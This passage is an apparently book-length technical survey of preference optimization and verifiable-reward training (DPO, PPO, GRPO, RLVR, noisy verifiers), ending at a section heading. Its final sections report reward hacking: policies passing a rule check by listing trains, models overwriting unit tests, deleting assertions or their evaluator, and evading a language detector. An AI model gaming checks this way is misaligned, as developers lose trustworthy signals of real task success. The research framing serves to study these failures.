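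Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, found a much smaller gap. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on five preference datasets, and trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs that DPO used. PPO did better on all five, by 0.7 points on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Part of the gain in reasoning may come from PPO-trained models writing out their steps more often.

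The choice of data mattered far more. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 before preference training. Improving the reward model, which DPO lacks, helped PPO only slightly. Enlarging it from 13 to 70 billion parameters nearly doubled the gain from best-of-n sampling but raised the average score after PPO only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly through better results on school mathematics.

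In these experiments, a well-tuned PPO run usually beat a single round of DPO on the same data, though the margin depended heavily on the task. All the experiments used models that are now several generations old.

### Why two stages can beat one

Any gap is puzzling because the two methods share an objective. The reward model learns from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons do, and the answers that the policy samples later add no human judgments. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that both methods produce the same policy if optimization is exact, the reward model and the policy can express the same set of reward functions, and the language model can represent the optimal policy. Researchers are still discussing whether real policies meet such conditions. *Understanding the Performance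 Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites a 2026 conference paper, *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (an estimator is misspecified if the truth lies outside the set of models it can fit).

To find out where theory and practice diverge, Swamy and colleagues compared one-stage and two-stage training while keeping everything else as similar as they could. Both versions used the DPO loss to train Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The one-stage version trained on human comparisons. For the two-stage version, they trained a scalar reward model on the same comparisons, starting from the same fine-tuned model. They then sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy and trained it on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring summaries. GPT-4o preferred the two-stage version's summaries 10 to 12 percentage points more often. An extra round with the reward model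 also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without any new human labels.

The results don't support several obvious explanations for the gap. Both versions had the same penalty for moving away from the reference model, so the penalty can't explain it. Nearly tripling the training set by adding prompts barely changed the result, though it should have helped if extra samples merely made optimization easier. The reward model didn't depend on unusually varied data either, since it still improved the DPO policy when all the training pairs came from a single model.

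Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging is simpler than writing. In a maze, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to give the right direction in every cell. If neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complex ones, two-stage training first finds a simple reward function and then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple reward functions. DPO has to search among all policies. Their explanation is supported by their finding that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy.

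If this account is right, the gap should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. They tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, which left little to plan, and the reward model added at most about 1 percentage point. In the second, they replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the output in the same order. A reward model can match this measure only by memorizing the reference summaries, and a policy that had memorized them could write them out itself. The reward model brought no improvement in this case.

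These predictions succeeded, though they are not very decisive. The account also implies that the gap should close with enough data, but the gap stayed about the same as Swamy and colleagues used more of the dataset. They take this to mean that even the full dataset is far too small, which is possible but hard to check.

### Explicit and implicit reward models

Swamy and colleagues also compared the reward functions directly and found that the scalar reward model ranked unseen pairs more accurately than DPO's implicit reward. They give the same explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model that represents it also has to generate text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that idea in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* and found evidence against it.

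Razin and colleagues ran their test on Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes through a graph that visit every vertex exactly once. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no fast general method for finding one is known, and most computer scientists doubt one exists. They trained two reward models on pairs of valid and invalid routes, both starting from Pythia-1B. One was an explicit reward model, their name for the scalar kind, and the other was an implicit reward. On new graphs, the explicit model picked the valid route 98.0% of the time and the implicit reward 99.3%. Yet the language model behind the implicit reward generated no valid routes, even for the graphs in its training data.

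The implicit reward depends on how much training changes an answer's probability, so a very improbable answer can have a high reward and remain very improbable. With a β of 0.1, correct answers can lead all incorrect ones by a reward margin of 0.3 even if their probability grows by a factor of at most e³, about 20. If the reference model finds a valid route once in a trillion attempts, the trained model may still need tens of billions of attempts to find one.

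Razin and colleagues trace the difference in accuracy to the way each score generalizes. An explicit reward model computes its score from a hidden representation, a list of numbers that the network produces after reading the prompt and the answer. If training adjusts only the final layer, one step on a pair changes the score of an unseen answer by a positive factor times

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h, h⁺ and h⁻ are the representations of the unseen, the preferred and the rejected answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a paraphrase of the preferred answer usually gains as well.

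An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of specific tokens, and raising one token's probability lowers others. If training makes "Yes" more likely as the first word, "Sure" becomes less likely, and an answer that begins with "Sure" may lose reward even though it means the same thing. Razin and colleagues prove that when answers are one token long and only the final layer is trained, an implicit reward ranks pairs of unseen tokens no better than chance.

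In a small experiment, researchers wrote four answers that agree with a statement and four that disagree, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models almost always preferred the wrong answer, with an accuracy of about 2%.

Real preference data gave less extreme results. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and measured how often each ranked a pair correctly:

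| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | similar chat pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | chat pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | similar mathematics pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | another mathematics benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

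Explicit reward models generalize much better than implicit ones to new wording, but not in every setting. Implicit rewards were 10 points ahead when training was on chat and testing was on mathematics and code, a result that Razin and colleagues do not explain.

The Hamiltonian cycle result doesn't refute Swamy and colleagues' account of the trained policies. A policy has to generate text, and Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of doing so may explain why DPO and two-stage training give different results. But token-level learning would also fit both cases in which the gap disappeared in Swamy and colleagues' experiments. One case used two-word summaries, which leave almost no room for paraphrase, and the other used ROUGE-L, which rewards exact words, so a preference for particular tokens would do little harm in either. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a task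 where judging is easy and wording hardly matters.

### Reward models that stayed

Many DPO pipelines kept a reward model to produce or select the training pairs. Rafailov and colleagues did this in their sentiment experiment, where they used the classifier to choose the preferred film review in each pair. Razin and colleagues list later examples. SimPO, a variant of DPO that works without a reference model, and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B both used reward models to label pairs, and the teams behind Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 used them to filter data. The labels in UltraFeedback, the dataset that gave Ivison and colleagues their best results, came from GPT-4 acting as a judge model.

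Labeling new pairs also addresses DPO's dependence on old answers. On a safety dataset, Xu and colleagues found that only 55.4% of answers were safe after plain DPO, partly because the starting model's answers were quite different from those in the data. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers first raised this to 71.8%. They then had the fine-tuned model write new answers, labeled these with a learned reward model, ran DPO and repeated the process. After four rounds, 99.9% of the answers were safe, about the same as with PPO, but they were clearly less helpful than PPO's.

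Labeling pairs for DPO demands less of a reward model than PPO does. The label depends only on which of two responses scores higher, so a model whose scores are too close together for PPO can still produce good labels. Labeling also ends before the policy update begins, so developers can inspect the pairs and discard doubtful ones. Repeated rounds of labeling and training bring back the sampling that DPO was supposed to avoid, but they still don't require a value model.

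Developers can do without a reward model only when they already have suitable preference pairs and are content with one round of training. If they need labels for the policy's own answers, they need some way to score them, such as the test cases Xu and colleagues used in their programming experiments.

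## Programmatic checks as rewards

A *programmatic check* is a reward function that developers write as code, such as the test cases in Xu and colleagues' programming experiments. These checks suit tasks whose results a program can inspect, mainly mathematics, programming and instructions with exact constraints.

### From an output to a score

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems. In one problem, Mrs. Lim sells 176 gallons of milk at $3.50 a gallon, and the reference answer for her revenue is 616. To score an output, a program must extract the answer from the text, parse it into a value and test whether that value equals the reference.

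To extract an answer, the program needs a convention for where the answer appears. The GSM8K check in *Tulu 3* takes the last number in the output. If the correct answer is 616, "She earned $616" passes, but "She earned $616 for the 176 gallons" fails because the program extracts 176. Other recipes tell the policy to put its final answer in a LaTeX box. Lambert notes that a simple pattern search can then find the answer, however the policy arrived at it.

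Parsing removes differences that don't affect the value. The strings "616", "$616.00" and "616 dollars" should all become the number 616, and 1/2 should equal 0.5. Algebraic expressions are harder to compare. To check whether (x + 1)² equals x² + 2x + 1, software can subtract one from the other and try to simplify the result to zero. No algorithm can settle this question for all expressions that contain functions such as sine and absolute value, so some comparisons end without an answer, and a developer has to decide what reward those outputs get.

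For code, the software extracts the program from the model's output and runs it in a sandbox on inputs with known results, under limits on time and memory. A sandbox is an isolated environment where faulty code can't damage the training machines. Lambert's tests for a Fibonacci function check that fib(0) is 0, fib(1) is 1 and fib(10) is 55. The reward is usually 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, though some setups give partial credit based on the share of tests passed.

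Lambert's sample solution computes each Fibonacci number by calling itself twice, and it passes all three tests. On a test of fib(50), it would need about 41 billion function calls and would exceed any ordinary time limit. Whether it earns a reward of 1 or 0 therefore depends on the test inputs and the sandbox's time limit.

Constraints in instructions, such as word limits, need the simplest checks. The Tülu 3 team added constraints from a fixed set of templates to ordinary requests, and each template had a checking function. To check a 50-word limit, a function can split the output at spaces and count the pieces. This function counts "state-of-the-art" as one word, while one that also splits at hyphens counts it as four. Neither function checks anything else in the output, so 50 words of nonsense would pass.

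Many recipes add a *format reward* for the layout of the output. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained with equally weighted accuracy and format rewards. The format reward required the policy to enclose its reasoning in a pair of tags, separating it from the answer. Tülu 3 instead applied a 10-point penalty to outputs that reached the length limit without ending. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe that starts with mathematics and then moves to other domains, has no format reward, on the grounds that it can hinder exploration.

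### Comparing rollouts with each other

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, replaces PPO's value model with a simpler baseline, the average reward of several rollouts for the same prompt. The advantage of rollout i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the policy writes 8 rollouts and 2 of them pass. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25. The population standard deviation, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, use in their definition, is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each passing rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each failing one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. (Software that computes the sample standard deviation, dividing by 7 instead of 8, gets +1.62 and −0.54.)

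In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so training raises the probability of all the tokens in the two passing rollouts, including any mistakes the policy later corrected. PPO's clipping then limits the size of the step. In the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek set the clip ratio to 10, a much looser limit than InstructGPT's 0.2, because lower values cut off the gradient for many tokens and hurt performance. GRPO also moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss, so the advantages depend only on the rewards.

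With pass-or-fail rewards and a pass rate of p within the group, the formula gives each passing rollout an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and each failing one −√(p/(1 − p)). The rarer result gets the advantage with the larger absolute value. In a group of eight, for example, a single pass gets +2.65 and a single failure gets −2.65.

If all eight rollouts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the group gives no signal. This happens often on very hard and very easy prompts. A policy that solves a problem 1% of the time produces a mixed group of 8 only about 8% of the time. Groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, are mixed 47% of the time but require eight times as many samples.

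In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) reports that his first serious run used a task so hard that every rollout failed, and the reward stayed at zero for 156 steps. In a later run on competition mathematics, 70% of the steps showed zero reward, and he nearly stopped it before realizing that the policy was learning steadily from the mixed groups, where some rollouts passed and others failed. He recommends logging the share of groups in which every rollout passed and, separately, the share in which every rollout failed. *Reasoning Curriculum* uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only mixed groups.

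Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the weights in a recipe that combines rewards. Suppose all eight answers are wrong, but four have the right format. Those four get +1 and the others −1, whether the format reward is worth 1 point or 0.1. In groups like this one, giving format a small weight doesn't reduce its influence.

### From learned verifiers to RLVR

In 2021, the term "verifier" referred to a learned model. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 models to solve GSM8K problems, sampled 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 training problems, and labeled each solution by whether its final answer was correct. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict the probability that a solution is correct. At test time, they sampled 100 solutions from the first model and selected the one with the highest verifier score. This helped about as much as making the model 30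 times larger. *V-STaR* (2024) treats "verifier" as equivalent to "outcome-supervised reward model", a reward model trained on whether the final result is right.

Cobbe and colleagues used a program that compares answers to produce the labels. That program needs the reference answer, which isn't available when a user asks a new question. A learned verifier can score a solution without it but, like other learned scorers, can give a wrong solution a high score. With 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to 400, and then began to fall, probably because a larger search is more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

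GRPO also started with learned scores. *DeepSeekMath* presents GRPO as a natural match for reward models because they learn from comparisons between answers to the same question. The paper's reward model learned from labels that a rule assigned by checking answers, much like Cobbe and colleagues' verifier. DeepSeek also tried a model that scores each reasoning step separately, which worked better than scoring only the whole output.

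In the same paper, GRPO with the learned reward beat a simpler online method that used the rule directly. The simpler method reinforced all correct answers equally and ignored wrong ones, whereas GRPO also pushed the policy away from low-scoring answers. Because the two methods differed in both optimizer and reward function, the comparison can't show whether the learned reward was better than the rule.

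Tülu 3 used the opposite combination, with programmatic checks as the reward and PPO as the optimizer. Its developers trained on about 30,000 prompts, half of them with constraints and the rest split between GSM8K and MATH, a set of competition problems. Each prompt came with a verifier, here a function that checked the output. A correct output earned 10 points and an incorrect one earned none.

Lambert traces training on correct answers to work from 2022 such as STaR, which fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning when that reasoning led to the right answer. *Tulu 3* called this approach RLVR and applied it to several kinds of task as one stage in training a general assistant. The stage raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%, on MATH from 42.0% to 43.7%, and on a benchmark of exact constraints from 81.1% to 82.4%. A reward model was still useful because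 PPO worked best when the value model started from its weights.

DeepSeek then combined GRPO with programmatic checks in R1-Zero, and that pairing became so common that people now often treat the two as one method. The record looks like this:

| System | Source of the score | How it was used |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K verifier, 2021 | learned model, trained on answer-check labels | picking the best of 100 solutions |
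| DeepSeekMath, February 2024 | learned model, trained on answer-check labels | GRPO |
| Tülu 3, November 2024 | programmatic checks | PPO |
| R1-Zero, January 2025 | programmatic checks | GRPO |

Both meanings of "verifier" are still in use, sometimes in the same paper. Chen and colleagues define RLVR as training with a rule-based verifier, then use that verifier's labels to train the policy to judge its own solutions. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy at judging another model's solutions from 45.6% to 62.3%. Training the same model to solve problems raised that accuracy only to 46.0%.

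### Rules for R1-Zero, reward models for R1

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning, on mathematics, programming and logic. Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions. The 10,400 steps produced 5.3 million rollouts, about 20 times as many as in InstructGPT's training.

On the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, R1-Zero's accuracy on single attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. A majority vote over several attempts reached 86.7%. The outputs grew longer and more often went back to check or revise earlier steps, although nobody had given the model examples of this. AIME is almost ideal for programmatic checks because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which leaves little room for extraction or parsing errors and means a random guess almost never passes.

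DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute and complicates the pipeline. R1-Zero's result fits this argument, but it doesn't measure how much worse a learned reward would have done on the same questions.

*Tulu 3* reports a small direct comparison in which training on GSM8K with the check alone worked better than adding a reward model's score to it. The added score also made average performance across benchmarks noisier. But that reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general preferences. A model trained to recognize correct mathematics, like the one in *DeepSeekMath*, might have done better.

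R1-Zero produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. For R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it added a programmatic reward equal to the share of words in the intended language. The language reward slightly reduced performance, but DeepSeek kept it because people prefer reasoning they can read.

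After another round of supervised fine-tuning, a second reinforcement-learning stage used learned reward models again. Rules still scored the reasoning tasks, while one of two reward models scored responses to general prompts. The helpfulness model was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, compared each pair four times with the order of the answers shuffled. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to interfere less with the reasoning. The safety model was trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, and it scored the reasoning as well as the final answer.

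DeepSeek used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that longer training on them can lead to reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that later versions extended to cover R1, argues that learned rewards became feasible only once the earlier stages had made the model's reasoning solid. That is a plausible reason for introducing them late, but it doesn't explain why DeepSeek still used them so briefly.

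### The case for checks

Verma's book, subtitled *What Broke & Why*, argues for checks on the basis of training runs, many of which failed, on one or a few GPUs. One argument is that checks need fewer computing resources. By the usual estimate, a reward model with 6 billion parameters needs about 12 billion arithmetic operations per token it reads, while comparing two numbers takes almost no time. The difference is smaller for code, since a sandbox has to start and run the tests, but there is still no reward model to train or keep in GPU memory.

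Checks are also repeatable, apart from flaky tests and sandbox failures. If the same output scores 1 today and 0 tomorrow, an engineer can look for what changed in the code or the environment. Verma recommends testing the reward function on handwritten outputs (good, bad and nearly right) before training begins, because a bug in the reward looks the same on the loss curve as a failure to learn. He also logs the version of the reward code and the parser with each output, so that old runs can still be interpreted after a fix. A reward model can have a version number too, but nobody can read its weights to find out why it preferred one answer.

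The most important argument for programmatic checks is that they hold up under optimization pressure. Gao and colleagues traced most of the damage from overoptimization to answers unlike anything in the reward model's training data. Checking whether an answer equals 616 requires no training data and works the same way on the five-millionth rollout as on the first. The policy can't raise its score by changing its style, because style doesn't affect the result of the check.

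Pass-or-fail rewards also avoid a problem that Razin and colleagues found in accurate reward models, which can give good and bad answers scores too close together to train on. A check separates the two by the full reward whenever a group of answers contains both.

Verma qualifies his case by saying that a check is hard to exploit when passing it is the same as doing the task, and that writing the check as code doesn't guarantee this. He rates the gap between check and goal as low for mathematical answers and low to medium for code with tests. The gap can be high for an agent that fills in web forms, because reaching the review page is easy to check but isn't the same as submitting the form. In one of his own runs, a search agent rewarded only for the overlap between its answer and the reference began to make far too many tool calls, and training collapsed.

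### What checks leave out

Even an accurate check covers only the part of the task that someone has specified. The RLVR stage for the smaller Tülu 3 model improved all three skills it targeted, but it raised the average over all benchmarks only from 64.4 to 64.8, and the safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the average rose from 75.9 to 76.0. With weaker KL penalties, the policy usually moved further from its starting point and the average tended to drop, and none of the checks used in training measured these losses.

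Checks on final answers don't evaluate the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues warned that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning, and their labels counted these as correct. This happens more often when the answer is easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess passes a quarter of the time. When it passes and some other rollouts fail, every token of the reasoning that led to it gets a positive advantage.

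Verma advises making a task verifiable if at all possible and using a learned reward only when that fails. This is sound advice for someone who can choose the task, but a company whose users ask for help with a presentation can't. If it replaces their requests with ones that a program can score, it will train a model for different work. Lambert makes the related point that progress in RLVR depends on having many varied problems with a way to verify them.

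The single number a check returns also depends on human decisions. Someone has to write the reference answers, choose the test inputs and decide which differences in notation matter. These are human judgments, as preference labels are, but a preference label covers only two particular answers, while a reference answer can score any number of new ones. In R1-Zero's training, the model generated about 26 rollouts per question on average.

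Some decisions that affect the reward don't look like part of it, such as the limit on output length. When Verma trained a policy on an arithmetic puzzle with a limit of 256 tokens per output, the limit cut off every rollout before it reached an answer, so all of them failed. With 1,024 tokens, only about 3% hit the limit, and a later version of the run reached nearly the maximum reward. When DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit to 65,536 tokens late in training, accuracy jumped. The checks stayed the same in both cases, but outputs that would previously have failed for being too long could now pass.

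Even carefully checked reference answers can contain errors. Cobbe and colleagues compared answers from several workers and estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K's problems contain serious errors, which could mean almost 150 problems in the training set. If a problem's reference answer is wrong, the check fails every correct output and passes any output that gives the same wrong answer.

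## What training does with a check that makes mistakes

A wrong reference answer makes the check reject correct outputs and accept wrong ones. These two errors affect training differently, as a GRPO group of eight rollouts shows.

Suppose two rollouts are correct, but the check rejects one because it gives the answer as 1/2 and the reference answer is 0.5. The accepted rollout gets an advantage of +2.65. The rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so training makes a correct output slightly less likely. If the check had rejected both, the group would have given no training signal. In both cases the policy loses information, but it can adapt by writing decimals, which doesn't make its mathematics worse.

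If the check accepts the two correct rollouts and a wrong one, all three get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong output as strongly as the correct ones. The problem is worse on hard prompts. If all eight rollouts are wrong and the check accepts one, that one gets +2.65.

### The slope of the reward

Let a be the policy's accuracy, t the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and f the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The expected reward is

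a × t + (1 − a) × f = f + (t − f) × a

This is a straight line in accuracy with slope t − f, which statisticians call Youden's index. A perfect check has a slope of 1. A check that accepts 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones has a slope of 0.8, so raising accuracy from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the expected reward from 0.34 to 0.50. If the slope is zero, accuracy doesn't affect the expected reward, and if it is negative, the expected reward rises as the policy becomes less accurate.

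Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* what GRPO does with such a reward. Subtracting the group's mean removes f, and the average advantage of correct outputs then exceeds that of wrong ones by the slope divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. At an accuracy of 0.25, this difference is 2.31 with a perfect check and 1.75 with the check above. In their simplified model, if the policy sometimes writes a correct output, any positive slope eventually drives the share of wrong outputs to zero. Errors that leave the slope positive only slow this down. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks with artificial errors in the check. Its accuracy rose when the slope was positive and fell when it was negative.

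However, real training runs stop long before they reach the eventual result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the final scores for a slope of 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for a check without errors.

Flipping a share x of all rewards gives a slope of 1 − 2x. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 experiment by Lv and colleagues that flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which left a slope of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although the formula predicts only slower learning at that level.

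In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on short programming tasks, with noise applied to groups of rollouts. At noise rates up to 20%, the model's reward on validation problems stayed within 1 point of the run without noise, though they caution that their confidence intervals allow larger losses. Flipping individual rewards did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report a loss of 3.0 to 4.7 points at a rate of 10%.

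### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 by 21.4 percentage points, even though a random reward has a slope of zero and so should teach the policy nothing. Correct rewards raised accuracy by 29.1 points.

"Spurious Rewards" attributes the gains from random rewards to a bias in the clipping that GRPO takes from PPO. With a clip ratio of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.02 stops gaining at 0.024, while the limit for a token with a probability of 0.85 is 1.02, which it can never reach. Random updates can therefore strengthen what the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math models often reason by writing code that is not executed, and under spurious rewards the share of outputs containing such code rose from 65% to over 90%. The same rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and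 OLMo 2.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) blames contamination, meaning the model had seen the test problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that spurious rewards make the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

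Part of the gain may come from better presentation of answers rather than better mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that Qwen's mathematics models are very sensitive to prompt format, and that leaving out the usual instruction to box the final answer can shift the starting score substantially. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found that the scores reported in *Spurious Rewards*, among other papers, disagree with official ones. If the starting score is too low, any training that gets the model to present its answers properly looks like progress in mathematics.

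Contamination can't explain all the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, also found gains on synthetic problems. They trained two snapshots of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of ordinary pretraining and one from slightly later, after some training on curated data. In each comparison, both snapshots learned from the same stored rollouts with the same random rewards. When the rollouts came from the later snapshot, the earlier snapshot gained an average of 2.9 points over 16 runs and the later one gained 13.7. Results varied enormously between runs. When the rollouts came from the earlier snapshot, the later snapshot gained only 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from 13.5% to 80%.

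Mao and colleagues also trained a snapshot on prompts in which random tokens replaced the mathematical problem. When they kept the instruction to solve a problem and put the answer in a fixed format, accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model could hardly have learned arithmetic from prompts with no problem in them, so training probably made it use skills it already had, including putting answers in the required format.

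A higher benchmark score after RLVR is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the reward, unless random rewards fail to produce the same gain. Verifier accuracy still matters, since correct rewards produced larger gains in Shao and colleagues' test and were the only ones that worked reliably on new problems. But the finding about random rewards casts some doubt on the reassuring results about noise, because 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

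### Errors with a pattern

The linear formula treats t and f as constants, which is reasonable if errors are random. The policy can then raise its expected reward only by being correct more often. If the check errs on outputs with some recognizable feature, the policy can also learn to produce that feature. Suppose a check accepts all correct outputs, and accepts wrong outputs only if they contain a certain word. If 1% of wrong outputs contain the word at the start, f is 0.01 and the slope is 0.99. Once every output contains the word, f is 1 and the slope is zero.

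Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built errors like this into an otherwise perfect check for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With the perfect check, models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters improved from a reward of about 0.2 to 0.9. The errors changed the outcome as follows:

| Error added to the check | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random false acceptances or rejections, at 20% or 50% | mostly a delay |
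| Rejects correct answers in a common LaTeX format | delay |
| Rejects correct answers in English | longer delay |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | stalls below the clean result |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | stalls, at 64.3% in one run |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | collapses, to 0.6% in one run |

The policies got around even the ban on English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify the text.

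The two trigger words had such different effects because "certainly" appeared at the start of ordinary, mostly correct working, while with "python" the policy wrote code that nobody ran and made up the code's output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a trigger's *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that a perfect check would give to outputs containing it. Common triggers with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common triggers with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative conditional advantage became rarer and did no harm.

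The error rate at the start of training did not predict the result well. The check that accepted close answers was accepting nearly every rollout by step 50, which left almost no training signal. A check that accepted wrong answers on only one side of the correct answer made fewer mistakes at first but produced a worse policy, probably because it trained the policy to aim too high or too low.

### Mistakes in real checks

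Programs that compare answers mostly make false rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the mathematical answers that such programs accept are correct, but the programs reject 7 to 14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42 to 65%. (Models that check answers make more false acceptances, and some inputs can trigger these at will.)

Tests for code sometimes accept wrong solutions and sometimes reject correct ones. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from GitHub. Each problem has some tests that fail on the original code and should pass after a correct fix, and others that should pass both before and after. Three engineers reviewed each problem before release. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64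 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these, and at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions.

OpenAI found faults in 82 (59.4%) of the 138 SWE-bench Verified problems it examined. It chose problems that models often failed, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower, but those 82 alone make up 16% of the full set. The tests also accept wrong solutions: Gupta and Joshi cite an automated attack that found a known-incorrect patch that passes for 28.5% of the tasks it sampled. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark, but software-engineering agents train on rewards from the same kind of tests.

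A policy doesn't always exploit such gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared ordinary test suites for short Python tasks with stricter ones. Gupta and Joshi report that the ordinary tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.2, and that false acceptances didn't become more common over 800 training steps.

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Their tasks describe a set of trains, label each as eastbound or westbound, and ask for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The check runs the proposed rule on the trains in the prompt, so a policy can pass by listing the eastbound trains. To catch this, the researchers run the same output on a copy of the task in which every train and car has a new name. A real rule still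 works, but a list of the old names fails.

Among 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 nano gave 368 answers that passed the ordinary check but failed on the renamed copy. GPT-5 gave 4, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gave none. Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR, but two OLMo 3 models trained with it also gave none, and OpenAI hasn't published how it trained GPT-5. Their training experiment, in which they trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, one on each check, is better evidence. With the ordinary check, the model's scores on the two checks separated at around step 250 and differed by about 3.5 points out of 10 by step 500. With the renamed copy as the check, they stayed together. The ordinary check correctly tested whether the labels matched, but matching labels was not the whole task.

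Policies that can access the checking software have more ways to exploit it. Helff and colleagues mention models that overwrote unit tests, deleted assertions or ended a program early to get a passing score. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Phi-4-mini came to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of rollouts, and its final accuracy was 1.2%. The effects may spread to other tasks. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, for the finding that reward hacking in production training generalizes into broader misalignment.

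### When the hacked share grows

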